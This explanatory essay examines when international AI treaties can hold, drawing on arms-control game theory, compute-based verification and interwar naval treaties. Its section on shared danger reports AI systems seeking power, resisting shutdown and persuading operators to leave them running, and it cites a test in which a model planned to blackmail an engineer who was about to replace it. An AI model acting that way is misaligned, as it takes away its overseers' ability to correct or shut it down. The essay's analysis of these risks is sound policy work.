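# Conditions for Successful International AI Treaties: Shared Interest and Verifiable Compliance

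## The two conditions and the terms needed to discuss them

An international AI treaty would be a written agreement between states to limit some of what they do with artificial intelligence (AI), such as how large a system they build or whether they let AI choose targets in war. States have long made similar agreements about weapons. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on arms control between rivals, Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states.

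Arguments about AI treaties often rest on the claim that states keep a treaty limiting a dangerous technology only if they share an interest in avoiding the danger and can check that the others comply. Parties share an interest when all of them, including rivals, would be better off avoiding or reaching some outcome together. With AI, that outcome is usually human extinction or a loss of control to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Checking compliance worries people most, because software is easy to copy and hide.

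### Where the claim comes from

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his research on neural networks, raised both conditions in an interview with Jake Tapper on 2 May 2023 (CNN, 2023). He said he had not signed an open letter asking for a halt to AI work because people in China wouldn't stop if people in America did, and "it's very hard to verify whether people are doing it." When Tapper asked about rules that governments and companies might agree on, Hinton thought agreement would be very hard on some matters, such as robots that fight wars. He expected the US and China to be able to agree on preventing an AI takeover, because a takeover would hurt both, as a nuclear war would.

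Hinton has said many times that countries will cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. A week later, on Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), he predicted that all countries would collaborate against a takeover because none of them wants one, but said he found collaboration on other AI threats harder to picture. He gave the example of fake videos, saying that governments could punish people who fail to label them, but some politicians would rather have the fakes. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him in Shanghai: "People cooperate when interests are aligned." He also said that any country that found a way to prevent a takeover would gladly share it.

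Hinton had become more doubtful by 2025. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an episode of the podcast One Decision, Sir Richard Dearlove suggested a worldwide disarmament treaty modeled on the Cold War talks. Hinton didn't think it was possible, for two reasons. He said nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, whereas AI has so many good uses that nobody will stop developing it. He also said AI is "much, much harder" to monitor, because inspectors would need access to everyone's servers, and nobody will grant that because it would let them see everything.

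So Hinton wants states to cooperate on research into making AI benevolent, and does not conclude that they should sign a treaty to halt AI. Such cooperation needs hardly any checking, because a country gains little by keeping a good safety method to itself if the danger is a takeover by anybody's AI. A party that secretly broke a limit on building AI, however, might pull ahead of its rivals. A party's temptation to cheat is what it expects to gain by secretly breaking an agreement. The stronger the temptation, the more checking a treaty needs.

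Vaynman describes the same relation for arms control generally. States that trust each other's incentives can restrain themselves informally, without monitoring. States that expect the other side to cheat sign nothing, and those that are unsure may sign if monitoring is extensive enough. This qualifies the "only if" in the second half of the claim, since states with little temptation to cheat can sometimes show restraint without checks.

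Advocates of a halt to superintelligence mostly accept that theirs is a high-temptation case. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, the speaker wants to verify that other parties are not doing dangerous work rather than take them at their word. Some advocates are more confident than Hinton that this is possible. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding a training run from resident inspectors to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller seeing the plane. The comparison assumes that the inspectors are already inside the building, but Hinton objects that governments won't let them in.

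### What keeping a treaty involves

If a company breaks a contract, a court can have its property seized. States have no such authority above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a world government, not disorder. States under anarchy look after their own security, and they sometimes cheat. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites Germany and Japan, which broke the arms limits they had accepted between the world wars. States also bargain for treaties that favour them, as when the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own.

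This section distinguishes four terms and uses the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to illustrate them all. The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

- Compliance is doing what an agreement requires. Here it meant destroying the missiles and building no more.
- Monitoring is gathering information about what another party is doing. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, and satellites photographed them from above.
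- Verification is judging from that information whether the party complies. Officials in Washington and Moscow each made this judgment for themselves.
- Enforcement is what the other parties do to a party caught cheating, from ending their own restraint to sanctions or force. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. No court settled who was right.

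Some writers use "verification" for the whole chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. The narrower sense is more useful here because a treaty can fail at any of the four points. Inspectors may collect plenty of information that governments then interpret differently, or everyone may agree that a party cheated and do nothing.

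Monitoring can be unilateral or cooperative. Unilateral monitoring is checking without the other side's help, by satellites, spies or intercepted signals. Cooperative monitoring includes inspections and shared instruments. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, argues that a ban on underground nuclear tests would be impossible to verify without the roughly 300 stations used to detect them. Training an AI system does not shake the ground far away as an underground explosion does, although it uses a great deal of electricity.

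Inspections that reveal more are more expensive, but the greater problem is the risk to the inspected state's security. Under the transparency–security trade-off, inspections open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. An inspector who comes to count missiles, for example, may learn where the defences are weak. Vaynman quotes George Shultz, the US secretary of state, weighing the intrusiveness of inspections against American security in 1988. Hinton describes an extreme case of the same problem when he says that nobody will open their servers.

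### What an AI model is made of

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, which is also a number, and the file that holds these strengths is called the model's weights. In 2023 Hinton estimated that large chatbots had about a trillion connections.

Engineers set a network's weights by training it, not by entering them by hand. They have the network predict, say, the next word of a text, adjust every weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. Training also includes later rounds that change a finished model. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Hinton explained on One Decision that programmers write only the code for how the network learns. Its behaviour comes from the data, so they can't correct it by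 changing a few lines.

Training produces an ordinary file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton describes 10,000 copies of one network on 10,000 computers, which share what they learn by sharing their weights. Destroying a computer doesn't destroy the model. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton saying that the model can be run again on any other hardware that can run the same instructions.

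Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and such a model is called open-weight. If the weights stay private, a competitor can still use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires much of the other's ability. Hinton thought in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had probably done this. The owner may not notice copying or distillation, because neither removes anything.

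The hardware is much harder to hide. Training and inference run on specialised chips, and developers of the largest models put thousands of them in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy-duty power supplies and cooling. Compute is the computing power that the chips supply. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 of these operations per second at its peak. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 10,000 H100s running flat out for 30 days perform

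10,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

One thousand H100s reach the same total in 300 days. To verify a limit on FLOP, the checker therefore has to learn both how many chips there are and how long they worked on a single project. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A party's hidden capacity is the chips it has not declared to the others.

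The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees compute as one of the most promising means of verification. Advanced AI requires it, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. Large clusters of chips can be detected, inspectors can count the chips, and governments can restrict who gets them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to share. Counting chips cannot show what they are used for, because AI hardware is dual-use, meaning that it serves civilian and military work, or permitted and prohibited work, equally well.

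### How AI could endanger every state at once

An AI system that acts on its own needs a goal and the ability to set smaller goals along the way. To get to the airport, for instance, you first find a taxi. Hinton used that example in an interview that Bennett and Cuevas published as *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, and added that one smaller goal, getting more control, helps with almost all the others. A system with a reasonable assignment could therefore end up seeking power. It could also resist being shut down, since it can't finish the task once it is off. If it were much more intelligent than its operators, it could persuade them to leave it running.

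This could happen without anyone intending harm, and having built the system would not protect the builder, because its own staff are the first people the system would have to get around. Unlike an ordinary weapon, which threatens the country it is aimed at, such a system would also threaten its owner.

Hinton cites a test in which a language model read emails about an engineer's affair, learned that the engineer was about to replace it, and planned to blackmail him. The experimenters had supplied both facts, so the test shows that a model can form such a plan but is poor evidence of how often one would.

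Researchers disagree about how large the risk is. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a transcript of a public interview, Hinton accepts a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years and calls such numbers "gut feelings." Fortune (2026) reports his estimate as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, thinks there is much less to fear. Hinton's interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, presented LeCun's argument that the language models of 2025 had no model of the world, couldn't plan, and would act against people only if someone designed bad intentions into them. Hinton answered that the models were improving on all those fronts and that AI would tend to seek power even if no one designed it to.

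The first condition depends on how large governments believe the risk is, whatever the true figure. A government that agrees with LeCun has little reason to fear a rival's AI except as a tool of the rival, so the shared interest almost disappears. Two governments that accept 20% could still disagree about which projects create the risk, each suspecting the other's.

### What a treaty could limit

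Proposals for AI treaties concern quite different activities, and some are far easier to check than others.

- **Training size.** Parties could cap the FLOP of any one training run, or promise to announce runs above a threshold. In a version that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the developer notifies its government or an international body, and the company that supplies the computing power confirms the notice before granting access. Large runs need many chips and much power, so there is something physical to look for. Developers could still rent data centres in countries outside the scheme. Size is also only a stand-in for danger: as training methods improve and distillation spreads, the same ability takes fewer FLOP, and a cap that meant something one year may mean little the next.

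- **Research.** A ban on certain lines of research would cover ideas, conversations and small experiments. There is almost nothing to count. Checkers would have to rely on interviews with staff, on records, and on employees willing to report their employers, who would need legal protection.

- **Model release.** Publication is public, so a promise not to publish weights is easy to check. A private transfer of the same file is not, and nobody can recall a file after its release. Parties could also agree to test models before releasing them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders can confirm, now or soon, that a developer followed a testing procedure, but it considers current techniques inadequate for verifying a model's inner workings.

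- **Military use.** Both conditions look weak here. Hinton recalls that he and others once urged the British defence minister to regulate weapons that choose their own targets. Half of the reply said that such weapons were far in the future, and the other half that they might be useful. Checking is no easier than agreeing, because a drone that waits for human approval on the day of an inspection can run different software the day after. Hinton's one hope is that the first large-scale use will horrify governments into mutual restraint, as he thinks gas did in the First World War.

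- **Incident reporting.** States could promise to tell one another when an AI system evades its operators or causes serious harm. An outsider would struggle to prove that a state had left something out. The temptation is smaller too, since silence mostly spares a government embarrassment and seldom wins it a military advantage. Some arms control agreements already rely on this sort of self-reporting, which Vaynman classes among the weaker tools. It is also among the cheapest, and it exposes few secrets.

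## Formal models of when states keep an arms limit

In 1961 the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Enemies can cooperate because an arms race costs both of them money and a war could ruin both. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites the definition at the start of an economic model in which two rival countries pause AI development. Also in 1961, another American strategist, Fred Iklé, asked what would happen after one side caught the other cheating. Detecting a violation achieves little if the inspectors' government does nothing or can't act in time.

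Later scholars put both ideas into mathematics. A formal model lists who decides, what they can do and what each outcome is worth to them. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no party would want to change on its own. Nobody knows what an AI race is worth to a government, so the numbers below are illustrations. They help to work out which facts matter and whether each one makes states more or less likely to keep a limit.

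### Two kinds of race

Suppose two countries can each either pause AI development or race ahead. In Gan's example each country has ordinary wealth worth 1, and the two compete for strategic control worth 4. They split the control evenly unless one races alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times what it then holds, minus its costs, so a pause by both gives each of them 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The game is symmetrical, so one country's payoffs are enough:

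| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Race** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Racing gives each country a higher payoff whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, racing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival races, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both countries therefore race and get 1.0 each, though each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't change the outcome unless a country that breaks it suffers for it.

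These figures make a lone racer half as dangerous as two. If a takeover by anybody's AI would hurt everyone, as Hinton believes, one racer might be enough to produce the whole 40% risk. Changing only that number lowers the payoff from racing alone to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, and the payoff from pausing alone to 0.4:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| **Race** | 2.2 | 1.0 |

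Now a country does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, which makes this an assurance game. Neither country wants to cheat on a partner that keeps the deal, but each fears being the only one to pause. A country gains 0.3 by joining a rival's pause and loses 0.6 by pausing alone, so it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause. Monitoring still matters in an assurance game, but more to reassure each country that the other is pausing than to deter cheating.

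The game the countries face depends on how dangerous a race is. Suppose a race carries the same risk whether one country races or both do, with everything else unchanged. Below a risk of 34%, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and between 34% and 70%, an assurance game. Above 70%, a country does best to pause even if its rival races.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three regions in a more elaborate model. Two firms choose from moment to moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. At low risk the firms race, at middling risk both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high risk racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour restraint. Fudenberg and Koh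 think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Which game AI developers are in is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects it, arguing that racing is itself risky, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race. Some company heads talk as if they were in an assurance game. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

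Whether rivals share an interest in a treaty also depends on who an accident harms. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the AI race, safe development is slower and costlier, and a developer who skips safety risks a disaster that harms only that developer. One developer's carelessness therefore doesn't threaten the others, so they have no shared interest for a treaty to protect.

### The condition for a deal without inspections

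*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why governments rarely agree to limit arms, even though two governments could in principle avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing to the division of power it would produce. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state can always prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

Their model has two states, A, which watches, and B, which might arm. In each period they divide a disputed good worth 1. They value the next period's good at δ times this period's, where δ is a number slightly below 1, so the total value at stake is 1/(1 − δ). A period goes like this:

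1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the good. The action could be a war, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it may secretly spend k on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then finds out that B is armed.
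4. If the attempt fails, A learns of it with probability τ. If A doesn't, B can try again in the next period.

Without a deal, B keeps its doors closed and arms, and A either puts up with this or attacks. Under a deal, A offers B better terms and B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, both go back to living without a deal. When A has only unilateral monitoring to rely on, a deal is possible if and only if

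δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. B spends k on trying to arm and succeeds with probability λ, one period later. Success gains it W − V, where W is what B can expect once armed and V is what it can expect without a deal. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. S is the joint gain from the deal, meaning the total value minus what the two states would get without one, and it is the largest reward A can offer for compliance. B loses this reward if its arming succeeds, because the deal is then over, or if the arming fails and A notices. The total probability of losing it is λ + τ(1 − λ).

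The first of three corollaries that Coe and Vaynman draw is that a deal without inspections needs better unilateral monitoring when the temptation to cheat is greater. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance of power much less when the other side has a hundred. Warships are easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and don't look like anything civilian.

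Under this condition, designers can also reduce the gain from breaking out instead of improving monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in controls, compares AI agreements by how much breaking out first would raise a country's chance of winning the race. An agreement that keeps this increase small keeps W close to V.

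### The ceiling on openness

If A's spies and satellites can't reach the required τ, B can raise it by letting inspectors in. The inspectors will see other things too. Suppose that openness sufficient for a detection chance of τ would be worth W_A(τ) to A in a war or an arms race. If that value is too high, A will take the information and break the deal itself. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a second condition:

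1 + δW_A(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left-hand side adds up what each state could get by reneging. A's best option is to exploit the open door. B's is to take this period's share (the 1 at the start), then shut the door and start arming. If the two options together are worth more than the total to be divided, no division will keep both states in the deal.

B's temptation to cheat thus sets the minimum level of monitoring, and B's need to protect its secrets sets the maximum. This is the transparency–security trade-off in formal terms. The third corollary is that when unilateral monitoring is not enough, a deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

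The second corollary is that if inspections revealed nothing useful except whether B was arming, there would be no ceiling and a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose A could see everything at once. If B cheated, it would get only what it would have got without a deal, because A would react just as fast in either case. A would therefore risk nothing by signing, and both would save the cost of the race. In this model a larger prize raises the floor but never rules out a deal by itself, contrary to the common argument that the prize in AI is too large for any treaty to hold. The obstacle is the other useful information that inspectors would learn.

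Coe and Vaynman name three things that ease the trade-off. A neutral monitor could report only whether a state complies, if both sides trust it and neither can infiltrate it. Better sensors make unilateral monitoring good enough on its own. Open societies have fewer secrets for inspectors to find by accident, so deals between two such societies should be easier. They test the theory against Iraq's weapons programmes, the arms talks between the world wars and the Cold War negotiations.

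### Adding a shared danger

The model deals with ordinary weapons. To see what a danger to everyone would change, take δ = 0.9, which makes the total value 10, with λ = 0.1 and k = 0.05. Let B's value be W = 7 once armed and V = 4 without a deal, and let A's value without a deal be 5.5. The joint gain S is then 10 − 4 − 5.5 = 0.5. The temptation is −0.05 + 0.09 × 3 = 0.22, and the condition becomes

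0.45 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 0.22, so τ must be at least about 0.43.

If an unrestrained race kills everyone with probability p, the three payoffs that involve a race fall to (1 − p) times their earlier values, while the value of the deal stays at 10.

| Chance p that a race kills everyone | Joint gain S | Temptation to cheat | Required τ | Chance that a persistent cheat arms before A notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
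| 0 | 0.50 | 0.220 | 0.43 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.207 | 0.15 | 42% |
| 10% | 1.45 | 0.193 | 0.05 | 68% |
| 20% | 2.40 | 0.166 | 0 | 100% |

These payoffs are set by hand to show the direction of an effect. In a solved equilibrium, W, V and A's value would instead follow from the two states' military prospects.

In this model, shared danger and detection partly substitute for each other. The danger only slightly reduces the temptation to cheat. It works mainly by making the deal worth more, so a state that cheats has more to lose. At p = 10%, the temptation has fallen by an eighth, while the joint gain has almost tripled. The danger also makes inspections safer. With no danger, A would break the deal if inspections made conflict worth more than 5.76 to it. At p = 10%, the corresponding figure, before multiplying by (1 − p), is 6.87, so inspectors can learn more before the deal becomes unsafe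 for B.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In one version of their model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. When the danger is low, restraint fails even if the delay is very short. When the danger is moderate, restraint holds if the delay is below some limit. When the danger is high, restraint holds however long the delay is.

The last column of the table shows that monitoring can deter cheating without reliably stopping it. At p = 10% the treaty holds because cheating isn't worth the risk, but a government that cheated persistently anyway would succeed about two times in three. That may be tolerable for ordinary weapons, but a treaty on a technology that could kill everyone would have to allow for governments that misjudge the odds, so it would need far better detection than the formula requires.

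The result also depends on generous assumptions. If the cheating government thinks its own secret project is safe and only other people's races are dangerous, W keeps its full value of 7, and the required τ at p = 10% rises from 0.05 to 0.11. If the treaty only halves the danger instead of removing it, the required τ is 0.14. τ can fall to zero only because the model assumes that successful arming becomes public and ends the deal, but a state that trained a powerful AI in secret might not reveal it.

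If a government puts p at zero and its rival offers it nothing extra for complying, it must face a detection chance of at least 0.43 to comply, however frightened the rival is. In a treaty with equal inspections for all, the party least convinced of the danger therefore sets the detection requirement for everybody.

A frightened state could offer its rival concessions. If A believes in a 20% risk and B in none, A should be willing to give up much more of the disputed good to get a deal, and the required τ falls to about 0.06. But this gives governments a reason to seem unworried, so that they can extract concessions. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) applies Schelling's point that both sides gain from cooperating, but each also wants the better half of the bargain. An official who looks too eager for arms control invites the other side to ask for political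 favours in return. Weisiger adds that leaders who see little cost in having no agreement don't negotiate at all, and he thinks the leaders of today's nuclear powers see little cost.

### What happens after detection

All these models rely on reciprocity for enforcement: if one party cheats, the other ends its own restraint. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that A can always credibly threaten to punish cheating by going back to having no deal, since A would then act as it would have if no deal had existed.

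In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, a country's threat to resume an AI race if its rival cheats is credible only while the danger is moderate. A country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Restarting recovers a half share of strategic control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk, but loses 0.8 to extra development and extra danger. If the chance of catastrophe when both countries race rose from 40% to above 53%, while the chance when only one races stayed at 20%, the cheated country would do better to keep waiting and let its rival win. The rival would then have a strong reason to race.

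Shared danger can weaken both the temptation to race and the threat to race in response to a violation. Which effect is stronger depends on how dangerous a lone racer is. If one racer endangers everyone as much as two do, then as the danger rises, the temptation disappears before the threat loses credibility. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race forever after any violation is credible up to a certain level of danger, and it sustains restraint exactly when both firms prefer permanent restraint to a permanent race. Above that level, restraint can survive without the threat, so the model has no range of danger in which the threat is needed but not credible.

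A response must also come in time. Gan supposes that monitors make m findings a month on average and that a secret breakout needs w months to become decisive, so the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A state that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it is caught in time, against 2.5 for complying. Cheating is therefore no better than complying when the chance of escape is at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 68%. If a breakout takes 12 months, an average of one finding every 31 months is enough to deter cheating.

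Monitoring costs money in this model, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat that expense as negligible next to the cost of arming. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, so there is a limit on monitoring in this model too, even if inspectors learn no secrets.

The window then shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret project that starts later has more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that one country starts six months behind the other. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it cheated two years later, it would need only 5.7 months. After month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the countries will pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement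 out from the beginning. Adding shared, verified safety research to the treaty extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

The dates depend on invented payoffs, but in every variation Gan tries, a treaty that stops training while letting chip stocks grow needs more monitoring each year. Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind takes 4.4 months to catch up and needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

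### Where the assumptions strain

In Coe and Vaynman's model, only one state can arm, but their appendix shows that the main results hold when both can. Three other assumptions matter more for AI.

The first assumption is that there are no false alarms. A may miss cheating, but never sees cheating that isn't there. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder without changing the results qualitatively. In the worked example with no shared danger, adding a 5% chance in each period that a false alarm ends the deal raises the required τ from 0.43 to about 0.73, because the deal is worth less to B if it may collapse however well B behaves. At 10%, no level of detection is enough. A shared danger also helps here. With p = 10%, even a treaty with a 10% false-alarm rate would work at a τ of about 0.31. The assumption fits AI poorly, because software that looks the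 same in permitted and prohibited uses seems likely to produce false alarms.

The models also assume that everyone knows the payoffs. Governments don't know the true p or one another's estimates of it, and sometimes can't tell whether the other side is weighing costs and benefits at all. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. They study an assurance game, in which each firm would rather stop if the other did. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to ruin. The chance that two sensible rivals race forever becomes small only when trust is high.

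Finally, these models include only two states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most were surely nowhere near the frontier, but cheap copying could bring more of them into the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories instead of countries and finds that each additional competitor gives all of them a stronger reason to hurry, because each bears a smaller share of the danger it adds. In this model, three racing labs complete in 18 months the development that would take 69 months under a common rule, and restraint by a single lab achieves much less than the rule would. Reciprocity is also harder to target with many parties, since a country that resumes racing to punish one cheater harms all those that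 complied.

### When knowing more makes things worse

The models above treat information about rivals as helpful, except for the military secrets that inspectors learn. In a model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, information about rivals can increase the danger. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level.

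In one model, two teams care only about winning safely, and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 3. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety and no disaster happens. A team that cut safety slightly would raise its chance of winning by a third of the cut, but because it wins half the time, the added risk of disaster would lower its expected payoff by half of the cut. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team will drop its safety to zero for a chance to win, and the stronger team must keep its safety level no higher than its lead to stay ahead. A team that leads by 0.4 can choose a safety level of at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 30%.

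In this model, knowing who is ahead causes the harm. A treaty requires knowing only whether a rival is building at all, but inspectors who count chips will learn both. The teams also choose only once, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, they cannot watch a rival and respond, which is how monitoring supports a treaty in the other models.

Their own model lets firms respond to each other, and more transparency still isn't always better. If news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, neither firm wants to stop first, and they can keep racing to certain disaster. Somewhat faster news can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately, because each firm now loses little by continuing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Very fast news restores the equilibrium. In this model, a half-built monitoring system could therefore be worse than none, but only at intermediate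 levels of trust.

### Technologies that are hard to limit

How much monitoring an arms limit needs, and how much states will accept, depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace both to two characteristics of dual-use technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military from its civilian uses, which depends on its physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert it. If the uses look alike, a limit needs more intrusive monitoring. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors examining a widely used technology also learn about whatever surrounds it, so states will accept less monitoring.

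They sorted 24 weapon technologies of the modern era by these two features. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970. Technology puts few obstacles in the way of a deal. | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate close inspection. |
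| **Many uses** | 16 cases, such as warships. Inspections are risky, but unilateral monitoring or limited inspections often suffice. | 5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". |

They find only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern fits the theory well, but the same two scholars proposed the theory and sorted the cases, and some cases offer no clear test. They looked for the effect of technology with all else equal, so the table does not show which technological obstacles a strong shared interest could overcome.

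Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They argue that a military AI system's purpose is hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings, and that governments will refuse this access because AI will be used throughout their militaries and economies. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI face insurmountable obstacles.

That conclusion is strongest for the kind of treaty they had in mind, which permits civilian AI and forbids some military AI. A treaty against loss of control could instead cap the size of every training run, whoever did the training, so inspectors would not have to tell civilian from military work. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the years between the world wars, a ban on all motor vehicles to limit tanks. Cheating would have been easier to spot, but the harm to civilian life would have been enormous, and they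 leave such deals outside their model. A cap on the largest training runs would also harm the economy, though less than a ban on all AI.

Moving the limit in this way reduces the inspection needed to verify compliance, but it doesn't make states willing to accept more inspection. Hinton objects to opening the servers because the data centres that inspectors would visit also hold company secrets and perhaps military ones. A neutral monitor, or instruments that check only one narrow fact, might help.

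Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities for technologies in the dead zone, since the effects of an action are easier to observe than the possession of software. They acknowledge that states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Responding afterwards might be acceptable for a cyberattack on a power grid, but it does not protect against an AI that escapes human control.

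## Arms-control and environmental treaties compared case by case

Coe and Vaynman tested their model on Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War rivals, using cabinet papers, memoirs and captured recordings to find out why governments accepted or refused each kind of check. The histories of biological weapons and the ozone layer fill gaps these three cases leave.

### Limits that rivals checked from outside

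After the First World War, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy wanted to avoid paying for another battleship race. The treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their large warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections. The governments thought they could manage without them because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies and reporters could see it. The British Admiralty expected to miss small excesses in tonnage but notice large ones, and accepted this. Small excesses did occur, as when several of Japan's heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.

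The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained reservists who were hard to count. Inspections might have helped, since Britain and France both thought that Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament effectively after 1919. But Coe and Vaynman find that Britain refused similar inspections at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If French inspectors had seen this, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise, made in the Locarno treaty of 1925, to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

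Allied supervision of Germany was less effective than London and Paris believed. From the mid-1920s the German army secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied officers had no right to go. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, since a government or company can rent data centres abroad.

The naval limits agreed in 1922 held for over a decade, although the powers kept spending on other weapons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and its obligations ended at the end of 1936. Warships were still as easy to count, but Japan's government had changed its aims and no longer wanted the limits.

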